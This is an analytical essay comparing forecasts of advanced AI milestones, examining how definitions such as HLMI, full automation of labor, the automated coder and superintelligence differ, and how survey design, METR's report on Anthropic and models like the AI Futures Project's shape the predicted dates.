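The original method uses task length. METR measures how long a task takes a skilled person and finds the length at which an AI system succeeds with a given reliability, such as 80 percent. The forecaster chooses the length that an automated coder would have to manage and estimates how fast the trend will get there. In April, Kokotajlo cut his requirement from tasks of three years to tasks of one year because he was impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. If the length doubles every four months, his median estimate at the time, that change alone brings the date forward by

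4 × log₂(3) ≈ 6.3 months.

So a personal judgment about one model moved the date by half a year. Lifland and colleagues now consider this a huge weakness of the method, because it is unclear which length corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any does. Forecasters also disagree about whether the doublings will keep getting faster.

Their favourite method uses coding speed-up, or how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. A speed-up of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so they subtract 1 and assume that the remainder doubles at regular intervals. If *u* is the speed-up today, *U* is the speed-up that corresponds to an automated coder and *D* is the doubling time, the wait is

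*D* × log₂((*U* − 1) / (*u* − 1)).

In August, Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current speed-up of 2, a speed-up of 20 for an automated coder, and a doubling time of five months. These give a wait of 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, and a date of May 2028. The table shows how the date changes if one of these numbers changes.

| Speed-up today | Speed-up needed | Doubling time | Automated coder |
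|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 1.2 | 20 | 5 months | May 2029 |
| 4 | 20 | 5 months | September 2027 |
| 2 | 32 | 5 months | September 2028 |
| 2 | 20 | 10 months | Early 2030 |

The values for today's speed-up are plausible. A METR study measured a speed-up of between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In an internal survey in April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4. By October, staff who used its most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. If that figure were accurate for coding, the formula would put the automated coder four months away.

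Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR regarded those answers as very weak evidence. Staff gave them with little effort in informal polls, and an individual who works faster doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor. The formula derives the doubling time from how the answers change, so the doubling time stays correct if people always overstate the part above 1 by the same factor. But if they exaggerate more as AI becomes more impressive, the forecast date will be too early.

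The third method uses the revenue of AI companies, presumably as a sign of how much useful work their systems do. Kokotajlo and colleagues noted in April that Anthropic's revenue was still growing tenfold each year, and that its coding product was earning 2.5 billion dollars a year nine months after release. Revenue has an advantage over self-reports because it reflects what customers spend, not what they say in a survey. However, it also depends on prices, competition and customers who never write code.

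The three methods gave similar dates in August, which Lifland and colleagues found somewhat encouraging. But the estimates share the rest of the model, so they could agree even if that part were wrong. Less than three months later, METR's report on Anthropic implied that AI was already making overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4 percent chance of that much acceleration by November.

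### OpenAI's automated researcher

OpenAI has set a date for a broader milestone than coding. According to The Indian Express, the company says it is "making strong progress" towards an AI researcher that can "further progress on deep learning and alignment" by March 2028. Alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as people intend.

OpenAI's wording doesn't specify how much of the research the system must do, whether people may help, or which researchers it has to match. A program that tidied experimental data would further progress on deep learning, though OpenAI surely means something more ambitious. The definition of the automated coder is easier to apply because it depends on a choice between two specific losses.

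March 2028 is also a target, and a company can aim for a date that it thinks it will probably miss. To compare it with a 50 percent year, we would need to know how likely OpenAI thinks it is to meet the target. The researchers surveyed by AI Impacts in 2023 put automation of the whole occupation after 2050, but OpenAI could meet its target with a system that does much less than that.

### Will a narrow milestone bring the others closer?

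People who forecast narrow milestones often expect them to affect the dates of all the others. Better coding AI would let researchers run more experiments and so build better AI, which would help automate the rest of research and then other work. METR says that automating AI research could bring AGI sooner, and that general-purpose robots able to do virtually all physical work could follow, especially if AI also automates robotics research.

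METR's November report on Anthropic is the best evidence that the first part of this process has begun. After 11 weeks of access to internal data and staff, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed roughly 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI. People still directed the research, so the effect doesn't depend on reaching any particular milestone.

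The evidence has serious gaps. Infobae notes that Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence METR considered most useful, and that the underlying index measures easily checked tasks and may exaggerate real improvement. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and noted its finding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

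Coding might also be too small a part of research for automating it to speed up research as much as expected. Suppose coding takes 30 percent of a research project's time, and waiting for experiments and deciding what to try next take the rest. Even if AI reduced the coding time to zero, the project would still take 70 percent as long, so research would go only about 1.4 times as fast (1 / 0.7). An automated coder would bring other milestones much closer only if it also reduced the remaining 70 percent, for example by designing experiments that need less computing power.

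The second argument for narrow milestones is that people can check the forecasts sooner. Nobody can check a forecast for 2098 in time to correct the method behind it, whereas the AI Futures Project discovered a large error in its model within three months. Outsiders may still struggle to tell when an automated coder has arrived. Anthropic had not released its most capable models when METR studied them, and a company could keep all its engineers long after the point at which it would rather lose them than its AI. One direct test would be to have some teams work without AI for a month while AI did comparable projects without engineers.

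The objection is that a company could reach any of these milestones while most occupations still needed people. Programmers can often check code by running it, so AI can practise on millions of problems with clear answers. A nurse has no such test for whether she has calmed a frightened patient, and AI would need a body to do a roofer's job. In 2025, readers took METR's results on task length to mean that AI would replace most workers within five years. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* argued that the study gave little evidence for this, because its tasks came largely from software and AI research.

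The argument and the objection can both be right. An automated coder could arrive in 2028 and bring full automation of labor forward from 2098 to 2060, leaving three decades in which most occupations still need people. The two can also be tested separately. If a leading company had an automated coder for three years, and AI improved no faster at freelance projects, robotics and other work that is hard to check, the claim that narrow milestones bring the others forward would look wrong. Coding benchmark scores wouldn't test that claim, because an automated coder should do well on them whether or not the claim is true.

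The objection would no longer be convincing if machines became able to do the work of most occupations, including nursing and roofing, within a year or two of the first automated coder. Evidence of that would be machines doing each job unaided through ordinary weeks, at least as well as the people who normally do it.

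## How these definitions relate to superintelligence

Superintelligence usually means AI that is far more intelligent than people. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defines it as any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Machines that can do people's work need not be that intelligent.

The idea dates back to 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".

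Both definitions concern mental work, so neither requires a machine that can do physical tasks. Both also require a large margin over people without specifying how large. Good's definition is stricter about breadth because it covers all intellectual activities, while Bostrom's covers only "virtually all" domains. A system that far surpassed everyone at science, law and strategy, but not at writing novels, could be superintelligent in Bostrom's sense but would not be ultraintelligent in Good's.

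Good argued that a machine meeting his definition would lead to an "intelligence explosion". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpasses people at all intellectual activities can design better machines than people can. Those machines can then design even better ones.

The argument gives a reason to expect machines to improve without human help, but it doesn't establish how fast. Suppose each machine designs a successor that is 40 percent more capable than itself. After ten rounds, the newest machine is about 29 times as capable as the first. But if improvements get harder to find and the gains halve each round, from 40 percent to 20 to 10 and so on, capability levels off at about twice its starting level.

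### How close each threshold comes

| Definition | What AI must be able to do | How well | Physical work | Cost limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom's HLMI | Most professions | At least as well as a typical human | Included | None |
| AI Impacts' HLMI | Every task | Better than human workers | Included | Cheaper than people |
| FAOL | Every occupation | Better than human workers | Included | Cheaper than people |
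| Good's ultraintelligent machine | All intellectual activities | Far better than the cleverest person | Not required | None |
| Bostrom's superintelligence | Virtually all domains of interest | Greatly better than people | Not required | None |

Müller and Bostrom's HLMI needs only average ability at each job, but it must be able to do most professions, which no person can. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* similarly notes that only a large group of top experts has expert ability in every field. It therefore places superintelligence beyond the level of such a group.

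AI Impacts' HLMI has to beat human workers at every task, so it is already superhuman in breadth, but its margin on each task could be small. For example, a machine that makes two mistakes where a worker makes three, and costs slightly less, is better and cheaper.

When HLMI arrives, AI is unlikely to be only slightly better than people at every task, because machines improve at some tasks faster than others. HLMI arrives only when they master the last task. If that task is plumbing, AI may by then have been far better than people at mathematics for decades. AI Impacts' HLMI could therefore arrive after Bostrom's superintelligence.

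FAOL doesn't require a single mind. An economy with a thousand occupations could have a thousand machines, each slightly better than people at one job and unable to do the other 999. Bostrom does allow for a collective superintelligence made up of many lesser minds, but these would have to work together and achieve far more than people can, so specialized machines that never communicate wouldn't qualify.

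Superintelligence does not guarantee HLMI or FAOL either. A superintelligent system that cost a million dollars an hour to run would not do anyone's job more cheaply than a human, and it might be unable to build a body for physical work. We therefore can't use the rule on stricter events to determine which comes first.

### Calling HLMI "superhuman AI"

Writers often use these terms interchangeably. In the abstract of their January 2024 preprint, Grace and colleagues report that 68.3 percent of respondents thought good outcomes from "superhuman AI" more likely than bad ones. In the journal abstract, they report the same result for "high-level machine intelligence AI". The journal's wording is more accurate because the survey asked about HLMI.

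The Washington Examiner's *AI 'superintelligence' would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim* used the stronger term to report on the same survey, but AI Impacts had asked about the long-run effects of HLMI and about human extinction from "future AI advances", without mentioning superintelligence. A reader who combined the headline with 2047, the survey's best-known date, could conclude that researchers expect superintelligence by then.

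In the November 2026 blog post *Quickly, There's No Time*, TheZvi observes that people who discuss timelines are talking about different things and that careful ones are precise. But the post can add to the confusion by using "superintelligence" for AI that can fully automate AI research. Such a system might know little about medicine or farming, and would then not meet Bostrom's definition.

The Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in advanced AI governance* finds that newer terms such as "foundation model" and "frontier AI" are similarly loose, and warns that definitions can affect whether laws are enforceable. If a country banned superintelligence, for example, a court might have to decide whether the ban covered a fleet of cheap robots with average abilities.

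### What surveys found about the step after HLMI

Müller and Bostrom asked respondents to assume that HLMI would exist at some point. They then asked how likely it was that, within two years of HLMI and within 30, there would be machine intelligence that "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions". AI Impacts has asked a similar question about AI that is "vastly better than humans at all professions", and another about the speed of technological progress. The table gives the median answers.

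| Event | Respondents | Within 2 years of HLMI | Within 30 years of HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI greatly surpasses every human in most professions | Müller and Bostrom, all responses | 10% | 75% |
| AI greatly surpasses every human in most professions | Müller and Bostrom, most cited authors | 5% | 50% |
| AI is vastly better than humans at all professions | AI Impacts, 2016 | 10% | 50% |
| AI is vastly better than humans at all professions | AI Impacts, 2022 and 2023 | 10% | 60% |
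| Technological improvement speeds up dramatically, for example tenfold | AI Impacts, 2016, 2022 and 2023 | 20% | 80% |

In one place, the preprint's text gives the longer period for the "all professions" question as 20 years, but its table and the 2022 questionnaire give 30 years.

Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave a higher chance of superintelligence within 30 years than AI Impacts' respondents did in 2016, although they were starting from a lower level of AI. One reason may be that Müller and Bostrom's question required AI to surpass people in most professions rather than all. Another may be that many of their respondents came from AGI conferences. The most cited authors in their survey said 50 percent, the same as AI Impacts' respondents.

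AI Impacts' question doesn't quite describe superintelligence either. Its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) explains "vastly better" as "vastly more capable or vastly cheaper". Suppose a machine drafts contracts slightly better than a good lawyer, at a thousandth of the price. If every profession had a machine like that, the machines would count as vastly better than humans, even though none was far above human ability. The 60 percent could therefore overstate the chance that respondents gave to superintelligence. But the question also covers plumbers and nurses, whose physical work a superintelligence need not be able to do, so the figure could also understate that chance.

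AI Impacts also asked respondents how likely it was that a modern version of Good's argument was broadly correct. The argument is that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI, and that this loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. Respondents chose from five probability ranges, and the median answer in all three rounds was "about even chance", or 41 to 60 percent.

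A caption in the preprint overstates this result by describing it as the chance that progress becomes more than ten times faster within five years of HLMI. The argument starts when AI does nearly all research, which could happen long before HLMI, and its conclusion is only that the loop "could" have this effect. Someone might agree with it and still expect a chip shortage to prevent the explosion. Grace and colleagues conclude that the median respondent did not expect a rapid acceleration overall but took the possibility seriously.

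These medians hardly changed between 2016 and 2023, even though the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier between the last two rounds. Respondents seem to expect the whole sequence sooner, with about the same time between steps.

The 2023 answers also imply a rough minimum for the later event. If HLMI has a 50 percent chance by 2047, and AI then has a 60 percent chance of becoming vastly better at all professions within 30 years, the chance that it does so by 2077 is at least

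0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, or 30 percent.

This estimate assumes that the second step is no slower if HLMI comes early, and it multiplies an average forecast by a median. For comparison, Adamczewski's figures for FAOL were 20 percent by 2051 and 50 percent by 2110, and a straight line between them gives about 33 percent by 2077. Automating every occupation should be much easier than becoming vastly better than people at all of them, yet the two probabilities are almost equal. The FAOL dates therefore look late compared with both the HLMI date and the answers about what follows HLMI.

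In October 2026, the website Cybernews polled 103 researchers about AGI and superintelligence, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian news report. Cybernews defined superintelligence as a system that considerably exceeds the best human experts across a wide range of intellectual fields. About 22 percent of the researchers thought AGI already existed, while 6 percent, or about six people, thought superintelligence did.

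In the same poll, 26 percent said AI could already help create better versions of itself, which could then continue the process with little human involvement. Most of them evidently didn't think this process had produced superintelligence yet.

### The AI Futures Project's milestones after the automated coder

The AI Futures Project divides the route to superintelligence into smaller steps. The superhuman AI researcher comes after the automated coder. Lifland and colleagues describe this step as roughly the point when a company would rather rely only on automated researchers than have a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. This test is much stricter than the one for the automated coder, which compares AI with the engineers a company already employs.

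The next milestone is top-expert-dominating AI, which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and can automate all white-collar work. It is as broad as Bostrom's superintelligence but has to beat the experts by only a small margin. The last milestone is superintelligence.

The project has revised its estimate of how long these steps will take several times. In its *AI 2027* scenario, published in April 2025, AI automates coding in 2027 and reaches superintelligence later that year, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns*. Its December 2025 model widened the gap from months to more than three years, with the automated coder in May 2031 and superintelligence in July 2034, as reported in 一色's Japanese trade article *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*.

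一色 links the later dates to limits on electricity, data centres and chips. But AI Futures Project says it moved its date for automated coding three to five years later mainly because it had improved the way it modelled the automation of AI research, and that any new evidence about AI mattered less.

In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues made another change that reduced the chance of a very fast sequence. Their model now reflects that a company has to train a new AI system before it can benefit from better algorithms. At that time, Kokotajlo's median year for the automated coder was 2027, and he gave the superhuman researcher a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029.

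METR's report on Anthropic then led the group to expect a much faster sequence. By November, they expected the superhuman researcher in 2027 if companies didn't deliberately slow down, and gave top-expert-dominating AI a 35 to 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028. The more confident members therefore think both milestones are likely within about a year.

The group tried several methods, which gave dates for the superhuman researcher from early 2027 to mid-2028. Extending the trend in how much Anthropic's staff say AI speeds up their work gave mid-2028, and extending the trend in the share of Anthropic's research that AI handles gave late 2027. When the group kept only the runs of its own model that matched METR's estimate of the current acceleration, the median was February 2027.

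All three methods depend on evidence from one company, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. TheZvi thinks the superhuman researcher is somewhat less than 50 percent likely to arrive in 2027, and worries that some people now expect full superintelligence that year rather than seeing it as a possibility.

### Superintelligence first, or every job first?

The project's sequence implies that AI will surpass people at research before it can do every job. AI research happens mostly on computers, so a system could be better at it than anyone but unable to mend a roof. That system could then help build AI that far surpasses people in other mental work too. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) also starts from the automation of AI research rather than of work in general. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua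 Bengio and senior figures from OpenAI and Anthropic.

Many members of the public seem to expect a similar order. Sacher and colleagues found that 39 percent of US adults expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, but only 5 percent of US workers expect it to be able to do at least 80 percent of their own work by then. However, making a single discovery is a narrower achievement than doing a job, and people know much more about the difficult parts of their own work than about the difficult parts of a prizewinner's work.

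If superintelligence did come first, FAOL might follow quickly. AI Impacts requires only that machines "could be built", so FAOL would arrive once a superintelligence had worked out how to make a cheap robot for each remaining job. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes FAOL as requiring "economic deployment", which contradicts the survey's instruction to think of feasibility. Under that description, FAOL would arrive later, because factories would have to make the robots and employers would have to buy them.

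The opposite order is also possible, with machines becoming good enough for one occupation after another without any system rising far above human level. Mertens and colleagues offer some support for this. They distinguish "crashing waves", in which AI suddenly becomes capable of a narrow set of tasks, from "rising tides", in which it improves steadily across many tasks, and they found mostly rising tides. If that continued, AI could become adequate at nearly all office work at about the same time. But they tested only text-based tasks suited to language models, so the pattern may not hold for physical work such as bricklaying or surgery.

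Full automation includes AI research, so it requires machines that do this research better and more cheaply than people. If such machines can keep improving AI, then by Good's argument superintelligence should follow soon afterwards. Full automation could last without superintelligence only if something held back progress, such as a lack of computing power or improvements that became ever harder to find.

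### Strong at mathematics, untested at wiring a house

AI's uneven abilities in late 2026 give some support to the view that research will come first. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. He worked on it with Anthropic's model Claude for about six weeks, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

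The proof consisted of about 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the communities behind Lean and its mathematics library certified the proof a day later. They confirmed that it was valid and that it proved the right statement, since a valid proof of an easier statement would not have settled the hypothesis.

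Official recognition will take longer. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. unwire.hk also reports that the proof covers one generalised form of the hypothesis, for Dirichlet L-functions, but not all the broader versions.

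Mathematicians also need time to understand the argument. Alpöge admits that he doesn't yet follow all of it. TheZvi reports that within a week, Anthropic had used Claude to cut the proof to 76,000 lines.

The evidence for other recent results is weaker. TheZvi mentions a proof by Anthropic that two classes of algebraic problems, VP and VNP, are different, but does not mention any independent check. OpenAI published a large collection of mathematical manuscripts in October and warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors.

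The Riemann proof did not come in the order that AI researchers expected. In 2023, the aggregate forecast put a 50% chance on machines solving a problem of this kind by 2050, three years after the equivalent date for HLMI and ten years after the one for wiring a new house. By 2026, AI had largely done the mathematics, but there is apparently no comparable public demonstration of a robot wiring a house. Claude had help from Alpöge, who steered the search towards certain ideas but says Claude far outpaced him near the end.

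The evidence that AI is worse at physical work is less direct. None of the mathematical results involves a robot, and neither the Remote Labor Index nor the tasks tested by Mertens and colleagues measure manual skill, so they can't show how far robots lag behind.

Epoch's tests on its own staff's work showed that AI also falls short at some desk work. In the same post that reported the shorter Riemann proof, TheZvi called AI "remarkably bad" at writing, though some users he quoted disagreed. On this evidence, a system can surpass most mathematicians at proving theorems without coming close to superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

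Mathematics may also be a poor guide to AI research. Lean can check whether a proof works, so a model can try thousands of approaches and discard the failures. An AI researcher has to choose which experiments are worth expensive computing time, and an idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) also cautions that results in mathematics don't by themselves show that general intelligence is improving in a self-sustaining way.

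AI's research taste, meaning its ability to choose promising experiments, is better evidence of whether superintelligence will come before or after machines can do every job than an AI proof of another famous theorem would be. In the runs of the AI Futures Project's model that matched METR's estimate, AI's research taste in September 2026 was typically about that of a median researcher. That figure comes from a model rather than a test. If AI stayed at that level for several years while robots and office systems kept improving, machines might be able to do every job before any of them became superintelligent.

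## Comparing forecasts made under different definitions

The years by which the published forecasts give a 50 percent chance of each milestone range from 2027, for the automated coder, to 2098, for FAOL. The table shows what each forecast covers. "None given" means the definition sets no limit or condition. The AI Impacts dates come from its latest survey, as Portfolio reported them.

| Definition | Scope | Human standard | Cost limit | Physical work | Feasibility or adoption | Condition | Who answered, and when | 50 percent year |
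|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom's HLMI | Most professions | Typical human | None given | Included | Feasibility | Science continues undisrupted; "never" answers left out | Four groups, mostly AI researchers, 2012–13 | 2040 |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues, lower threshold | 90 percent of paid tasks | Typical human | None given | Included | Feasibility | "Never" answers left out | People at AI conferences, 2018 | 2043 |
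| Gruetzemacher and colleagues, higher threshold | 99 percent of paid tasks | Typical human | None given | Included | Feasibility | "Never" answers left out | People at AI conferences, 2018 | 2068 |
| *Forecasting AI Progress* | More than 90 percent of economically relevant tasks | Median person paid to do the task | None given | Included | Feasibility | None given | Machine learning authors, 2019 | 2060 |
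| AI Impacts' HLMI | Every task | Human workers | Cheaper than people | Included | Feasibility | Science continues undisrupted | Authors from six AI venues, 2024 | 2042 |
| FAOL | Every occupation | Human workers | Cheaper than people | Included | Feasibility | None given | Authors from six AI venues, 2024 | 2098 |
| LEAP's AGI | 90 percent of non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | Professional at the 90th percentile in 2025 | Five times the human cost | Excluded | On sale, and most panelists agree that it exists | Agreement comes before 2100 | Expert panel, spring 2026 | 2050 |
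| Metaculus, weakly general AI | Four tests | College-educated person | None given | Excluded | Public demonstration or credible claim | None given | Metaculus users, October 2026 | 2027 |
| Metaculus, general AI | Four tests | At least some people | None given | One model car | Public demonstration or credible claim | None given | Metaculus users, October 2026 | 2030 |
| Automated coder | Software engineering | The company's own engineers | None given | Excluded | An AI company has it | Companies go as fast as they can | Kokotajlo and Lifland, August 2026 | 2027 and 2030 |

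Without its condition, LEAP's date would be about 2057 or 2058.

### Which events imply which

If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, they can also do 90 or 99 percent of tasks and the work of most professions. AI Impacts' HLMI therefore implies Müller and Bostrom's HLMI and all three definitions based on a share of tasks. It also implies FAOL, if an occupation is just the tasks that make it up. FAOL implies Müller and Bostrom's HLMI, because machines that beat people in every occupation at least match typical people in most of them. Both of AI Impacts' milestones cover software engineering, so an AI company with machines that met either milestone would have an automated coder.

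These implications depend on a generous reading of the wording, in which "human workers" means people at least as good as the median worker and machines that "could be built" count as machines that "can" do the work.

Other pairs of events could happen in either order, including those that Müller and Bostrom's 2040 and Gruetzemacher's 2043 refer to, which are machines being able to take over most professions and machines being able to do 90 percent of tasks. Machines might be able to do nine-tenths of the tasks in every profession but not take over any profession, because each has one task they can't do, such as the pharmacist's talk with a confused customer or the electrician's work behind an old wall. They might also be able to take over 51 professions out of 100 but be useless in the other 49, which would leave them short of 90 percent of tasks.

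LEAP's AGI and AI Impacts' HLMI could also arrive in either order, because each definition is stricter in some respects. LEAP's is stricter on quality, if "human workers" in AI Impacts' definition means ordinary workers. It requires AI to outperform a professional who is better than 90 percent of colleagues, while machines that met AI Impacts' definition might translate only a little better than the average translator. LEAP's is more lenient on cost and breadth. For example, a system that met it might be unable to change a tyre.

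If "human workers" includes the best worker in each field, though, HLMI implies that AI has all the abilities LEAP's definition requires, at an acceptable cost. To meet that definition, the AI would then need only a commercial release and the panel's agreement.

Nothing in the table strictly implies that a system has passed Metaculus' tests, because machines might do all the world's work without ever taking a two-hour Turing test. Passing the tests also doesn't imply that machines can do any particular job. Even meeting the criteria of the stronger Metaculus question doesn't imply meeting those of the weaker one, because only the weaker one includes the Atari game.

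### Easier events with later dates

By the rule on stricter events, any event that HLMI implies should have a 50 percent year no later than HLMI's, which is 2042. Four such events have later years: 2043, 2060 and 2068 for the three shares of tasks, and 2098 for FAOL. No forecaster necessarily made a mistake, because different people gave these dates. The people who forecast shares of tasks also answered in 2018 and 2019, long before AI Impacts' latest respondents.

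When forecasts put the harder of two events earlier, the difference in difficulty cannot explain the gap between the dates, because the harder event should come later. Something else, such as who answered, when they answered or how they understood the question, must have had a larger effect.

The rule can also replace an old forecast with a bound. A reader who accepts a 50 percent chance that machines will be able to do every task by 2042 should also accept at least a 50 percent chance that they will be able to do more than 90 percent of tasks by then, whatever researchers said in 2019.

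### 2061 for every task, 2060 for nine-tenths of them

Two surveys held three years apart give a better idea of whether researchers pay attention to the threshold. In 2016, researchers who had published at NeurIPS and ICML gave even odds that machines would be able to do every human task by 2061. In 2019, researchers from the same two conferences gave even odds that machines would be able to do more than 90 percent of tasks by 2060. The higher threshold has the later date, as it should, but one year is a very short time to automate the last tenth of human work. Gruetzemacher's respondents had allowed 25 years just to get from 90 to 99 percent.

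Even the order of the forecasts depends on how they are calculated. AI Impacts averages respondents' probabilities for each year. *Forecasting AI Progress* instead found the median of each of the two numbers that define respondents' gamma curves, and drew a single curve from those medians. Applied to the 2016 answers, this method gives 2058 for machines being able to do every task. That puts the harder event two years before the easier one, though the difference is not statistically significant.

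Perhaps respondents read both definitions as "AI that is as good as people" and ignored the rest. That would explain the near tie, but several differences between the surveys could also have hidden a real effect of the threshold:

- In 2016, respondents had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. In 2019, the main sample apparently did not, which should have made its dates later.
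- The last year in the fixed-years format was 40 years ahead in 2016 and 50 years ahead in 2019, which may have led to later dates in 2019.
- Researchers may have become more cautious in between. The 49 people who answered the "every task" question in both years gave a later date the second time, though perhaps only by chance.

Each of these would have made the 2019 date later, offsetting the easier threshold. The 2019 definition also had no cost requirement, which should have made its date even earlier.

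*Forecasting AI Progress* interprets the nearly equal dates as evidence that researchers' views were stable. That follows only if the two events are about equally hard. If doing 90 percent of tasks is easier than doing all of them, researchers had become more pessimistic, because they gave the easier event the date that others had given the harder one. The 49 repeat respondents moved in that direction. But the forecast for an AI-written bestseller moved earlier in the 2019 survey, from 2059 to 2034, which does not suggest pessimism about AI in general.

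People distinguish between definitions when they see two together. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month tournament in which superforecasters and experts debated long-term risks. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the tournament's AI forecasts with the institute, reports that a later survey asked how likely two events were by 2070. "AGI" meant cheap AI that could fully substitute for human labour, or a comparably profound transformation. "Transformative AI" meant a year in which world output exceeded its previous record by more than 15 percent. The superforecasters gave AGI a 13 percent chance and transformative AI 3.8 percent, while the experts gave 25 and 16 percent.

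Still, respondents who see two similar questions in one survey can guess that its organisers expect different answers. A cleaner test would randomly give half of a sample the "more than 90 percent" wording and the other half the "every task" wording, and keep everything else the same.

### Mix-ups in print

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* uses two definitions of HLMI. Its summary correctly describes AI Impacts' version as machines outperforming humans at every task. Its chapter on definitions quotes the "most human professions" version and correctly credits Müller and Bostrom. But its chapter on forecasting methods presents that quotation as the wording Grace and colleagues used in their survey, although none of their respondents saw it. The chapter then reports that asking about full automation of labor instead moved the median by more than 69 years.

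The mistake makes AI researchers look more sceptical than they were, because their date for most professions should have been earlier than 2047, perhaps by decades. According to the review, language models drafted most of its text, and human reviewers had to correct drafts that "conflated distinct concepts". It is unclear whether a model or a person made this mistake.

A table in Hadshar's post makes three studies appear to agree to within eight years. One row lists 2060, 2061 and 2068 as 50 percent years for "~HLMI", but the first date is for more than 90 percent of tasks, the second for every task and the third for 99 percent. The "~" marks the match as rough, and the post has notes on how definitions of advanced AI relate. Gruetzemacher's date for 90 percent of tasks, 2043, would have been a better match for the first, and using it instead of 2068 would have widened the row's range to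 18 years.

The same table includes dates for transformative AI from Ajeya Cotra, who built a widely used model of when computers will be powerful enough for it. The post quotes her view that HLMI is "a stronger condition than transformative AI", because machines that merely complement workers could also transform the world. HLMI does require greater abilities, but it doesn't strictly imply transformative AI. Cotra defines transformative AI by its impact, which must be at least as profound as the Industrial Revolution's, whereas HLMI only has to be feasible. If governments banned machines that could do every task, HLMI would exist without transforming the world.

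Sometimes the definition explains little of the difference between forecasts. The tournament also asked about an "advanced AI" that could pass a two-hour Turing test, answer questions in many fields, solve programming problems and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. Metaculus' question on general AI is similar, but requires building a model car instead of learning the game. Building the car is presumably harder, so Metaculus should have had the later date. But in October 2022 Metaculus users gave 2040, while the tournament's experts gave 2046 and its superforecasters 2060. Who answered must have mattered more than the difference in tasks.

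Another problem arises when people confuse a forecast date with the number of years left until that date. One team in the tournament wrote that AI Impacts' timeline had become about eight years shorter between 2016 and 2022. In the figures AI Impacts first published, the date moved only two years earlier, from 2061 to 2059. The other six years were the time that had passed between the surveys.

Loose definitions can also create a false trend. According to Playtech, 22 percent of the 103 researchers in the Cybernews poll of October 2026 thought AGI already existed, 24 percent expected it within two years and 19 percent in three to five years. The median respondent therefore expected AGI by about 2030. Cybernews asked about a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks as well as a well-trained person, which is far less demanding than handling every task. The 12-year gap between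 this forecast and AI Impacts' 2042 is therefore not evidence that researchers moved their forecasts for human-level AI forward by 12 years in less than two years.

### A procedure, worked through for 2042 and 2050

Two forecasts are directly comparable when they have the same event, conditions, survey date, and method for turning people's answers into one year. If the events differ but one implies the other, a consistent forecast puts the easier event no later than the harder one. If neither implies the other, reporting a range with both definitions is safer.

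AI Impacts' forecast of 2042 and LEAP's forecast of 2050 are for different events, so part of the eight-year gap could come from the definitions.

Nor do the conditions. LEAP's date moves to about 2057 or 2058 once it includes the chance that the panel never agrees. AI Impacts' date assumes that science continues without major disruption. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of a disruption that prevents HLMI. The outright chance reaches 50 percent when the conditional chance *p* satisfies

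0.9 × *p* = 0.5, so *p* ≈ 0.556.

The 2024 curve would have to rise another 5.6 percentage points after 2042. In Adamczewski's version of the 2023 curve, the probability rose by 1.9 points a year on average between the 20 and 50 percent years, and by 0.5 points a year between the 50 and 80 percent years. If the 2024 curve has a similar shape, that rise would take 3 to 12 years, which gives an outright date between 2045 and 2054.

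The AI Impacts respondents answered in December 2024 and the LEAP panelists about 17 months later. Between the 2023 and 2024 surveys, the forecast date for HLMI moved five years earlier in 14 months, and at that rate it would have reached about 2036 by May 2026. But it had hardly moved between 2016 and 2022, so the trend is a poor guide. The Forecasting Research Institute has some evidence that opinion shifted modestly during part of those 17 months. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, LEAP's experts raised their average forecast of AI's importance in 2040 from 7.86 to 8.06 on the ten-level Technological Richter Scale.

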